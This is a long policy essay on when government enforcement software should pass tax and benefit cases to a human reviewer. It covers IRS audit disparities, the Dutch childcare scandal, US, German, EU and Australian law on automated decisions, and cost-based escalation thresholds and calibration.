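Who gets flagged matters partly because the review itself can cause harm. About two thirds of EITC audits take place before the IRS pays the refund, and it holds the money until the audit ends. A single parent with three children and an income below $47,000 could be waiting for as much as $6,143 from the credit alone.

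Nearly all EITC audits are done by mail. The taxpayer has to understand the letter and find documents that prove where a child lived for more than half the year. School or medical records may be enough, but people who move often or have informal living arrangements will struggle to produce them. If the IRS receives no reply by the deadline, it generally disallows the credit. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* notes that eligible people can lose the credit because they cannot manage the process, and that the experience may discourage others from claiming it.

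Escalating a case to a human examiner, which agencies usually present as a protection, can leave someone who made no mistake without money for weeks and searching for paperwork that other claimants never have to provide. If one group faces this three times as often as another, it bears more of the burden of enforcement even when every examiner reaches the right answer. An agency can reduce that burden by paying people while it asks for evidence, as HMRC now does for a month. It could also count, for each group, the people it examined without finding a fault, excluding cases that closed only because nobody replied.

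### Whether people choose more fairly

Officials might do no better than an algorithm if they picked the cases themselves, and the Dutch evidence suggests that they can do worse. In July 2013 the benefits office asked for a monthly list of all applicants' nationalities so staff could look for unusual increases among particular groups. In two fraud investigations, staff requested the details of every applicant with a certain nationality. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, judged that using nationality to search for organised fraud was also discriminatory.

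The office also took part in an anti-fraud team that investigated whole childcare agencies. In April 2014 the authority classified 317 clients of one agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters, although inspectors had visited sixteen of its childminders and found no evidence of fraud. Almost all of the clients had dual nationality. The risk model could not have singled them out for their dual nationality, because it counted them as Dutch. The team assumed that 80 percent of the parents in such cases were guilty, but the authority had no figures to support this. According to DutchNews.nl (2019), half the parents at a daycare centre in Almere lost their benefit, and almost all of those who did had foreign backgrounds.

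The model probably played a smaller part in the scandal than its fame suggests. At 100 claims a month, it would have sent about 8,400 to staff in the seven years from 2013 to 2019. Even if every one had led to a false accusation, most of the 26,000 parents in the early estimate would have got into trouble some other way.

The risk score could also reflect the suspicions of the people who compiled the tax authority's blacklist. An article in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about failures of automated systems, says that being on the blacklist raised a person's risk score for childcare benefit. An audit showed that the authority had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance".

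American figures are somewhat more favorable to human selection. The IRS chose Black and other taxpayers for in-person audits at roughly similar rates, and the racial gap arose almost entirely in audits by post. But in-person audits cover different taxpayers and errors, so the comparison does not show that examiners would choose EITC cases more fairly. Elzayn and colleagues also say they cannot rule out that the IRS treats higher-income Black taxpayers differently because of race, since people may help select those cases.

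One advantage of a model is that outsiders can test it. The Dutch regulator could date the nationality indicator because the office had kept the model's scorecards, although it had not documented the training before March 2016. The regulator learned much less about the officials' searches because the employee responsible had deleted them, and nobody could establish how often they had run or what staff had done with the results. The American researchers could change one target in a simulation and see the gap reverse, which nobody can do with an official's habits. This advantage depends on an agency keeping the records and letting someone examine them. If an AI agent chooses cases, the agency would need to log what it searched for as well as whom it selected, and let outsiders examine the log.

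### What the IRS has changed

IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to Congress in September 2023 that internal work had confirmed the study's general findings, and he promised substantially fewer postal audits of the EITC and similar credits (IRS, 2023). According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the division that handles most of these audits started 183,607 of them in fiscal 2023 and 86,521 the next year, 53 percent fewer. The division moved staff to other audits, and the number of those more than doubled.

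The cut spares many people an audit and narrows the gap between Black and other taxpayers in percentage points, but it does not by itself make the selection fairer. If the IRS halved the 2014 audit rates for EITC claimants, it would audit 1.50 percent of Black claimants and 0.52 percent of others, and the ratio between the two rates would stay the same.

The IRS has been slower to change how it selects returns for audit. In 2024 it introduced a new scoring model within the Dependent Database. It also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing details about parents, which helped much more with mothers than with fathers. Two pilots go further. One, which began in August 2024, uses machine learning to find doubtful business expenses on the returns of people who claim the EITC or similar credits, and audits those returns by post. It tests the study's suggestion that the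 IRS should pursue larger amounts of unpaid tax, using audits that might cost less than full business audits. The other, planned for fiscal 2025, would use a machine-learning model instead of the existing rules to check claimed children. The IRS expected results about a year after that pilot started.

When TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS had done a preliminary analysis of race under the new scoring model but considered it too early to release findings. It had no target for reducing the gap. It agreed to check the demographics of its audits every year and told GAO it would start excluding taxpayers who never replied from its success rate.

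Both promises depend on specialists whom the IRS has been losing. Its Research, Applied Analytics and Statistics unit estimates taxpayers' race, which the yearly check requires. In March 2026 GAO reported that the unit had lost 63 employees who worked full-time or part-time on AI.

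## Legal rules on which decisions need a person

HMRC's managers chose where staff would check a case, and the IRS chose to let software select most of its EITC audits, but for some decisions the law determines whether a person is needed. Under US law this depends on how a penalty came about, under German law on whether the official has any choice to make, and under EU law on how seriously the decision affects someone. Australia has no general rule. In August 2026 its Parliament passed a law that lets computers exercise some discretion, and less than three weeks later an independent MP introduced a bill that would generally forbid this.

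### United States: penalties that a computer calculates

Congress added section 6751(b) to the US tax code in 1998 because it was concerned that IRS examiners were using penalties as bargaining chips. The IRS may not assess a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the person who first determined it has personally approved it in writing. The section exempts certain named penalties, chiefly those for late filing, late payment and underpaid estimated tax, and "any other penalty automatically calculated through electronic means".

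The exemption makes sense for a late payment, where the penalty is a percentage of the unpaid tax for each month. It is harder to justify for a substantial understatement of tax, which costs the taxpayer 20 percent of the underpayment. An individual becomes liable when the understatement exceeds $5,000 or 10 percent of the correct tax, whichever is larger. A computer can apply that test, but it cannot calculate whether the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, in which case no penalty is owed.

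Suppose a taxpayer reports $12,000 of tax and should have reported $20,000. The understatement is $8,000, so software can propose a penalty of $1,600. (The warehouse worker with the unexplained $6,000 of wages would escape this penalty, because $720 of tax is far below the limit.)

In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the US Tax Court held that an IRS penalty needed no supervisor's approval because it was automatically calculated. A married couple had claimed a large deduction on a frivolous theory about "lawful money". IRS software worked out the tax and the penalty and issued the notice of deficiency without an examiner. The couple had no plausible excuse, so the court did not have to consider a taxpayer who had a good excuse but never received the IRS's letter.

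Treasury regulations issued in December 2024 take the same approach. A penalty counts as automatically calculated if an IRS program generates the notice that proposes it. The exemption ends if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an IRS employee considers the reply before the agency issues a notice of deficiency or assesses the penalty. That employee's supervisor must then approve the penalty.

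Two people who receive the same $1,600 proposal can therefore get different amounts of human review. If one writes back, two officials deal with the penalty. If the other has moved and never sees the letter, no official considers the penalty, and the law doesn't require one to.

This is less odd given that Congress wanted to restrain examiners from threatening penalties to win settlements, which software doesn't do. A taxpayer who doesn't respond can also petition the Tax Court, provided the notice of deficiency arrives. But the exemption fits badly with penalties that depend on a person's conduct, because a mismatch in the records cannot show how careful the taxpayer was. The National Taxpayer Advocate has asked Congress to require that an employee determine every negligence penalty and a supervisor approve it.

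Under the 2024 regulations, the exemption for automatically calculated penalties ends only when an employee considers the taxpayer's reply, so the regulations do not settle what happens when an AI agent considers it instead. If an agent read the letter, rejected the excuse and issued the notice, the IRS could argue that the penalty was still automatically calculated. The taxpayer could answer that judging an excuse is not calculation. The taxpayer's reading seems better, because Congress exempted penalties that a machine calculates, and an agent that decides whether an illness excuses a missed deadline is doing an examiner's work.

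### Germany: automation only where there is no discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a decision fully automatically if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is an official's freedom to judge whether a case meets a standard. It exists only in the few fields, such as exam marking, where courts defer to that judgment.

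An ordinary vague term doesn't create such a margin if the courts fully review how officials apply it. The wording of section 35a therefore allows an authority to automate some questions that call for evaluation, as long as a statute permits it. The section applies only to decisions made wholly by machine, so an AI agent may draft a discretionary decision for an official to make.

Taxes and social benefits have their own procedural codes. Section 155(4) of the tax code lets the authorities assess tax entirely automatically, using the information they hold and the taxpayer's statements, unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. One such reason is an entry in the field of the return meant for circumstances that need an official's attention. A taxpayer can therefore bring in an official before the authority has decided anything, whereas an American taxpayer has to wait for a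 notice and dispute it.

Section 88(5) governs the risk software that sorts the returns. The software must send enough randomly chosen cases to officials for a full examination, and officials must examine whatever it flags as needing a check. Officials must also be able to select cases themselves, and the authorities must regularly review whether the software is achieving its purpose.

Random selection is the most useful of these requirements because, like the random audits in the American EITC study, it shows what the selection software misses. German law forbids publishing details of the risk software that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. That may stop tax evaders from learning how to avoid a check, but it also makes it harder for outside researchers to find a fault like the Dutch nationality indicator.

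For social benefits, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code also permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. The authority must consider important facts the claimant reports that the automatic procedure would not have found. Unlike section 35a, section 31a does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions from full automation.

Lawmakers can also make a decision eligible for automation by removing the discretion. The 2016 law that introduced automatic assessments did this with the surcharge for filing a tax return late. Normally an official decides whether to impose it, and must not do so if the taxpayer credibly shows that the delay was excusable. But once 14 months have passed since the end of the tax year, the surcharge is mandatory, apart from a few listed exceptions, so a computer can impose it. The authority can still extend the deadline,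 but otherwise a good excuse no longer prevents the surcharge. The surcharge is 0.25 percent of the remaining tax for each month begun, with a minimum of €25 a month. A person who owes a small amount for 2025 and files on March 5, 2027 instead of July 31, 2026 is eight months late and pays €200.

### European Union: when a score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies in Germany. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right covers both discretionary and rule-bound decisions.

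Article 22 has three exceptions. The decision may be necessary for a contract, the person may have given explicit consent, or EU or national law may authorise the decision and provide suitable safeguards. A lender usually needs one of the first two, and must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. A tax office would normally rely on the third, and the GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something such a law could cover. Article 22 therefore mostly requires that enforcement agencies have a law with safeguards authorising their automated decisions, and a national parliament can still decide that no official needs to see the case beforehand.

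In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid the article by having an employee confirm whatever the software proposes, which could otherwise mean that the decision was not "solely" automated. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. She asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, and it described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that only the lender made decisions.

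The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the borrower might get no explanation of the score, because the lender could not give one and the agency would not have to. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

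The SCHUFA reasoning could also apply to enforcement. The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare claims knew that a claim had scored high but couldn't see why. If an official withheld money mainly because of the score, a court might treat the score as the decision. The argument is weaker if the score only prompts an investigation and the official then decides based on the documents. A court would therefore need to know what the official did with the file, which is harder to prove than whether an official was present.

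The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as part of a wider package of changes to digital law. The new text would list when a purely automated decision is allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to one. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help lenders more than tax offices, which would still need a law to authorise their decisions. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before it becomes law.

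Britain has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows significant automated decisions that don't use sensitive data, subject to safeguards. These include human intervention, which the law firm Burges Salmon discusses in its guide, *The Data Use and Access Act 2025*. A parliamentary committee wants the safeguards strengthened. It warned that a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the result, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026).

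### Australia: whether a computer's letter is a decision

Australian courts have considered whether a computer can make a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer owed tax and interest. In December 2014 he received a letter in which the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as including the interest, by the end of January. He paid, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest. An officer had entered details into a template, and a computer had generated the letter from it. The officer had not decided to waive the interest.

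Two of the three appeal judges sided with the tax office. They thought a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it, and that this case had only the outward sign. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with automated systems, and that people should be able to rely on what an agency tells them in a formal letter.

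Under the *Pintarich* ruling, a person may be unable to hold an agency to a favourable letter, and an unfavourable one may fall outside the laws that let courts review "decisions". The ruling may not apply to a benefit agency that builds a system to decide claims, because the agency intends the results in a general way, while the letter in *Pintarich* differed from what the officer had intended. German tax law avoids the question by treating the authority as having made up its mind when the machine finishes processing (section 155(4)).

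Australia's Parliament does something similar one statute at a time. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel explains that a bill typically treats the system's decision as the decision of a named person, usually the minister or the head of the agency. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) count 46 such provisions by 2024, many without any safeguards, in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. The provisions make a named official answerable for a decision, but they don't ensure that anyone has considered it. Under one provision, jobseekers lost their payments even though nobody had exercised the discretion to let them keep the money.

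It is hard even to find out how much agencies automate their decisions. In October 2025 the Australian Information Commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies with the power to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they used automation, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

### The disability insurance law of August 2026

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. In May 2026, the government introduced a bill to change the scheme. The NDIS (2026) announced that Parliament passed the bill on August 19 and the Governor-General signed it the next day. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as in force.

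The law lets the agency's chief executive arrange for computers to make "evaluative determinations". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues know of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorises computers to make such determinations.

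The power is narrower than the definition suggests, because the chief executive must issue a "standard operating procedure instrument" before a computer can make such a determination. The instrument lists circumstances and the outcome that always follows from each. Every circumstance must be objective enough for a program to detect, and a case that fits none of them goes to an official. In the memorandum's example, software could approve a claim for a cheap piece of equipment that appears on an approved list and fits the participant's existing plan.

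The department says this keeps truly discretionary cases with people. Its best argument is that many determinations are only technically evaluative. The agency may not pay a claim unless the chief executive "is satisfied" that it arrived on time and in the right form. Satisfaction is a state of mind, so checking a date counts as an evaluative determination. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day. At one minute each, checking them by hand would take almost 1,500 officials a full working day.

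The law lists only four provisions for automation. Three concern claims and payments, and the fourth governs what goes into a participant's plan under the older planning rules. The department wants computers to help sort the supports in those older plans into groups. The minister can add any other provision of the NDIS Act by an instrument that Parliament may disallow. If the provision involves an evaluative determination, the minister must be satisfied that adding it is appropriate. The department left out the rules for the new kind of plan that starts in April 2027 because it has not worked out how it would use computers for those plans. UTS (2026), the university that houses the Human Technology Institute, warned that the bill would allow software to decide a person's support needs and access to funding. The minister would first have to add the provisions on access and on new plans, but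 the provision on the contents of older plans is already listed.

Debts are not on the list, though the minister could add them. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) describes safeguards that the Senate added the day before the bill passed. The agency must tell participants that they have a debt and why, and give them 28 days to respond. It must then tell them whether it will recover the money and why. An explanation would have helped the people who received Robodebt notices, but these steps do not guarantee that a person makes the decision.

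Parliament set firmer rules for cases where people do not reply. The agency can suspend a participant's plan if it cannot reach them, but it must first try at least five times by the person's preferred means, with three to four months between the first and last attempts, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Attempts do not count while the person is in hospital, in an institution or homeless. Software could still follow this fixed rule, and the rule would have spared many people in the earlier schemes, who lost money after one or two unanswered letters.

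The provisions for correcting errors are weaker. The chief executive can replace a computer's decision with a better one but cannot delegate that power. If software handled every claim and got one in 10,000 wrong, 66 cases a day would need the chief executive's attention. Participants keep the rights of review they would have had against a human decision, but the law creates no new ones. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the computer's decisions are lawful, but failing to do so does not by itself invalidate them.

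### Chaney's bill and the government's plan

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on September 7, 2026, which would apply to the whole federal government. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill's main elements as transparency about where agencies use automation, human oversight with a power to override high-risk decisions, and a fast right to review. The bill would also prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) by OPAX, a parliamentary tracking site. The bill would regulate automation that other laws authorise, so it would cover the NDIS.

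The bill is still before the House of Representatives, and no stage has been recorded since the day Chaney introduced it. It has little chance of passing without the government's support, and the government has its own plans. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reports that in July ministers announced that the Attorney-General would develop a framework for federal agencies' automated decisions. Three years earlier, the Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended considering such a framework.

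*Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), the policy paper behind the bill, accepts that automation can make routine decisions quicker and more consistent. It classes cancelling a welfare payment as a possible high-risk use, and says a person should have to check the results of high-risk uses and be able to change them. The paper also cites a survey of 761 people in Chaney's constituency, in which nearly 85 percent wanted human oversight of all automated decisions. People who answer an MP's survey on this subject probably care about it more than most, so the figure is poor evidence of what Australians in general want.

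A tool for assessing older people's care is a stronger example in support of the bill. Since November 2025, human assessors have interviewed applicants and entered the answers, and the tool has set the level of funding. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, assessors could not override the tool's decision, even when someone whose health had worsened was classified at a lower level. A Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported that Chaney told Parliament the government's eventual fix covers only "clearly incorrect" results.

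### Arguments over automating discretion

Parliaments give officials discretion because they can't foresee every case. Brennan and colleagues argue that fixed categories defeat this purpose by leaving out whatever is unusual about a person. They quote the New South Wales Ombudsman, who considers a system unlawful if it stops officials from genuinely exercising their statutory discretion. Australian and British courts have long allowed officials to follow a policy if they remain willing to depart from it in an unusual case. An instruction that a certain fact must always lead to a certain outcome prevents such departures, so it needs statutory authority, which the NDIS now has.

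The NDIS procedure refers a case to a person only if it matches none of the listed circumstances, so it can miss some of the unusual cases that the department says go to a person. Suppose an agency may accept late claims, but its instrument provides that a claim more than 30 days late always fails. A woman whose claim is that late because she was in intensive care matches the listed circumstance. The program rejects her claim without checking why it was late, and no official sees it unless she seeks a review.

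Brennan and colleagues also argue that even sophisticated AI is rarely capable of a nuanced assessment of individual circumstances. This is the weakest part of their case, because an AI agent can read a hospital letter and take it into account, and language models are improving quickly. Better models could even widen the NDIS power, because the legal test is whether a program can ascertain a circumstance. Older software could ascertain a date, but an agent might also ascertain that somebody was too ill to file. The remaining objections concern authority, meaning who answers for the decision and whether the person affected can put their case to someone able to change it.

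Several disability and welfare groups oppose the new power. In its *Supplementary Paper* (2026), People with Disability Australia asked Parliament to prohibit automated decision-making in the scheme altogether. The ban would also cover the date checks, delaying payment of 660,000 claims a day for the people it is meant to protect. According to abilityNEWS, ACOSS, the national welfare council, made a narrower complaint that automating decisions that call for discretion and judgement could recreate the conditions for Robodebt.

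Robodebt is a poor argument for a ban on automating discretionary decisions, because the amount of a debt was never discretionary. The same is true of several other wrongful enforcement schemes.

| Step | Did the law give the agency a choice? | Likely effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's fraud findings | No, intent was a question of fact | None, unless it covered evaluative judgements too |
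| Robodebt's averaged debts | No, the debt depended on actual earnings | None |
| Australian jobseekers' cancelled payments | Yes, from April 2022 | An official would have had to choose |
| HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions | Yes | Little, because staff carried out each one |
| Full repayment of Dutch childcare benefit | No, as courts read the law until October 2019 | None |

A ban on automating discretion would clearly have covered only the jobseeker cancellations. Michigan and Australia lacked evidence for the debts they claimed, and the Dutch repayment rule was itself disproportionate. The ban would have let all three of those systems run without a person. The German test has the same limit, because it protects people only where the law already lets an official be lenient.

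A ban on automating discretionary decisions keeps them with people but does not make them any better. Dutch grant officers once used their discretion to give girls less money because girls could sew. A published list of relevant circumstances would at least have shown applicants what counted, and a court could have removed sewing from it.

Brennan and colleagues propose an exception that would partly answer the objection about volume by letting software exercise a discretion when the result is clearly and unambiguously to the person's benefit. An agency could automatically approve the cheap equipment or waive a penalty, but an official would have to make any refusal. The software's mistakes would then mostly be approvals and waivers that should have been refused, which cost public money, and no one would lose a payment because software exercised a discretion. The exception would not help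 with refusals that involve judgment only in form, such as those for a late claim. For these, Parliament could drop the words "is satisfied" and make the deadline a plain rule. That is harmless for a date, but lawmakers can use the same technique to remove an excuse, as the German surcharge for late filing shows.

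## How an escalation threshold is set

Laws that permit automation rarely specify which cases an agency's software should pass to a person, so the agency has to set the threshold itself, often as a number. It can start by comparing how much harm each possible mistake would do. On that basis, it might let the software act only when it is very likely to be right, close the weakest cases, and give the rest to staff. This depends on how accurately the software scores cases, so the agency also has to keep checking cases that nobody would otherwise look at.

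### What can send a case to a person

Agencies can use five kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Staff receive cases scoring between 20 and 90 out of 100 | Cases where the model is confident and wrong |
| Sum of money | A person approves every penalty above $5,000 | Small debts that a poor household cannot pay |
| Time | A person opens any suspension that has lasted two weeks | Harm in the first two weeks |
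| Event | The person disputes the debt or reports hardship | People who never saw the letter |
| Category of case | A person judges every excuse | Errors in the categories left to software |

A lender might hand a borrower to a human collector once the debt passes 300 yuan or is six days overdue. Such limits are easy to apply and explain, but they are a poor guide to whether the agency is right.

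Because each trigger has gaps, an agency can escalate a case when any one of them applies. A dispute should go to a person even if the case scored 99 out of 100, since the reply may contain facts that were not included in the score. A dispute trigger would not have helped the people in Michigan who never saw their questionnaires, but a category trigger covering every finding of intent would have sent their cases to a person.

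Of the five, only a score estimates how likely the agency is to be right about a particular case, so the agency can calculate a score threshold from the harm that wrong decisions would cause.

### Deriving the review band from costs

Suppose a program proposes a penalty that has probability p of being right. A wrongful penalty costs $1,000, counting the harm to the person and the work of reversing the penalty. A missed case costs $200, and a review costs $25. Assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes.

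| Choice | Average cost | If p = 0.05 | If p = 0.60 | If p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1,000 × (1 − p) | $950 | $400 | $10 |
| Close | 200 × p | $10 | $120 | $198 |
| Review | 25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |

Acting costs no more than a review when 1,000 × (1 − p) is at most 25, so p must be at least 0.975. Closing the case costs no more than a review when 200 × p is at most 25, so p must be at most 0.125. The agency should act automatically at or above 0.975, close the case automatically at or below 0.125, and review everything in between.

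Each threshold depends on the cost of a review and the cost of one kind of error. If the agency raised its estimate of the cost of a wrongful penalty to $5,000, the upper threshold would rise to 0.995 and the lower one would not change. With no reviewers, the agency would act whenever p exceeded 0.83. At that point, acting and closing the case both cost $167 on average, so a review that cost more than that would never be worthwhile.

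The engineer C. K. Chow derived the original version of this rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), after earlier work on machines that recognise printed characters. Chow's machine could decline to answer when it was unsure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two possible answers when both kinds of error are equally bad. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and declining as a loss of 0.2, the machine answers only when one of the answers has a probability above 0.8. The band in which it declines runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and is centred on 0.5. The band for penalties is higher because a wrongful penalty counts as five times as bad as a missed case.

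Real reviewers do make mistakes. If they reach the wrong result 5 percent of the time, a review costs $25 plus 5 percent of the cost of the error they would make:

25 + 0.05 × [200p + 1,000(1 − p)] = 75 − 40p

Setting this equal to the cost of closing the case, and then to the cost of acting, gives a range for review from about 0.31 to 0.96. Most of the change is at the lower end. When p is 0.2, closing the case costs $40 on average and reviewing it costs $67, because the reviewer might impose a penalty by mistake. Reviewers' mistakes are therefore a reason to close more weak cases without review.

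Automation bias does more damage than random mistakes. A reviewer who approves everything the program proposes adds $25 to the cost of acting and prevents no wrongful penalties, so under the formula no score would justify a review.

### When there are too few reviewers

An agency may not have enough staff to review every case in the band. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, start with a fixed number of reviews and look for the two thresholds that make the best use of them. If both kinds of error are equally bad, reviewers should take the cases closest to 0.5 to get the most cases right. In the penalty example, they should start with cases near 0.83, where the expected harm from the better automatic choice is highest.

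The agency can get the same result by treating each review as though it cost more. Suppose staff can handle the caseload when a review is priced at $100 instead of $25. With perfect reviewers, the band shrinks from 0.125–0.975 to 0.50–0.90. People who score 0.90 would have had a reviewer if there were enough staff. Software now penalises them without review, although about one in ten did nothing wrong.

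*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose escalation threshold falls as the backlog grows. The system sends a case to an expert when the language model's chance of being correct is below 1 minus the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error. Otherwise, the model's answer stands. If escalating costs $25 and an error costs $1,000, the threshold is 0.975. The cost of escalating includes the extra waiting it causes, which grows quickly with the backlog. If reviewers finish one case a day and each waiting case costs $1 a day, clearing a queue of 10 costs $55 in waiting, while clearing a queue of 20 costs $210.

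When the review queue is full, the system issues the model's answer without review. Saketos and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and medical questions, where no one lost money over a wrong answer. In enforcement, the same default would let an agent penalise people without review when staff were too busy to check its decisions.

An overflow case should stay in the queue, with no penalty and no suspended payment in the meantime. At p = 0.95, acting costs $50 on average and closing costs $190, so an agency that had to choose at once should act. But the agency can usually wait, and if a month's delay costs $5, waiting and then reviewing the case costs $30. Delay costs more when the agency is paying someone who may not be entitled, though for HMRC an extra month of Child Benefit would have cost at most about 3 percent of the estimated savings. If a legal deadline is about to expire,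 the agency has to weigh closing the case against finding a reviewer at short notice.

If cases that reviewers can't get to end in penalties, an agency also has an incentive to employ fewer reviewers, because it can collect more that way. HMRC did not plan to do this when it moved its payroll check to the end of the enquiry, but a shortage of experienced staff still led to families losing their payments.

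Giving each reviewer more cases may not help either. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as changing with the work a person has already done, and sets lower and upper limits on their workload. If tired reviewers in the penalty example erred 15 percent of the time instead of 5, the band where escalation is worthwhile would shrink to about 0.55–0.94.

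### Calibration

These calculations treat the score as the true probability that a penalty is correct, which requires the score to be calibrated. For example, about 95 percent of penalties scored 0.95 should be correct. Muric and Minton assume perfect calibration. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which are impossible to know in practice.

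A modest error in the confidence score can be expensive. If only 90 percent of decisions scored 0.98 are correct, each automatic penalty costs $100 on average rather than the $20 the agency expects. Reviewing the case would have cost $25.

To check calibration, an agency can group finished cases by score and compare the scores in each group with the true outcomes. This requires reliable records of those outcomes. Michigan could not have calibrated a score on its own fraud findings, because many recorded only that someone had failed to answer a questionnaire.

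A language model's stated confidence can be an unreliable basis for escalation. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) studied content moderation at Reddit, where they work, and found that standard output confidence stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 even when the model reversed its classification. An agency that applied the 0.975 threshold to such a number would sort cases almost arbitrarily.

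Models that are equally accurate can also differ in how well they recognise their own mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent rated its confidence in its answers, and low-confidence answers went to human review. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To reach a target of 76 percent accuracy, people had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. An agency choosing by accuracy alone would have picked GPT-5.4, which needed about a third more reviews.

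A target of 76 percent would be far too low for penalties, but the testing method carries over. Chatrath and colleagues choose the threshold on one set of cases, freeze it, and test it on others. The threshold passes only if the lower end of the statistical estimate meets the target. If it fails, nobody may adjust it and try again on the same cases. The result for the whole system is

share automated × accuracy of those cases + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

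If an agent decides 70 percent of cases with 98 percent accuracy and reviewers decide the other 30 percent with 90 percent accuracy, the system is right 95.6 percent of the time. The reviewers' accuracy has to be measured on the cases the agent passes to them, because those are likely to be harder than average.

Calibration can also decay. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested whether dropping the least certain predictions makes the remaining ones better, using film ratings among other data. When the uncertainty came from having little information about a new user, average error fell steadily as the system dropped more predictions. When people's tastes had changed over time, dropping the least certain tenth reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping a quarter raised it to 1.035. The confidence measure was based on the number of past ratings, so it was high for users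 with long histories even if those histories were out of date. A tax office could make the same mistake with someone who has filed for twenty years and lost their job in March. Basing confidence on how much several models disagreed worked better but did not fully remove the problem.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold depends only on how sure the system is, not on whether a person would do better on that case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2018) and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) address this through learning to defer, in which the system trains on both the right answers and experts' past decisions. It might then refer a case to an official when it is 80 percent sure, because officials get such cases right 95 percent of the time, and keep a case when it is 60 percent sure, because officials do no better than chance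 on cases like it.

Later work has tried to make these ideas practical. Training normally requires every expert's answer to every example, which is expensive. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, matched the accuracy of the standard method with fewer than 40 percent of the expert queries. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) points out that most systems learn their rule from old records and then keep it. Its method keeps learning which agents are good at which tasks, within limits on how much work each can take.

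The system built by Saketos and colleagues also learns during operation, but it gets feedback on the model's accuracy only from the cases it sends to an expert. After a lucky run of correct answers of one kind, it could overestimate their reliability, stop sending them for review, and never correct the error. To avoid this, it uses a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back.

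In enforcement, the more basic difficulty is finding correct answers to learn from, because often the only record is what an official decided. A system trained on the decisions of Michigan's investigators would have treated all their fraud findings as correct, including the 44 percent that the agency later withdrew.

### Random audits as a condition for automation

Once software decides a group of cases alone, the agency learns whether those decisions are right only from people who complain. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, therefore separates the score, which ranks cases, from permission to act on it. An organisation should automate a range of scores only when enough recent random audits from that range show an acceptably low error rate.

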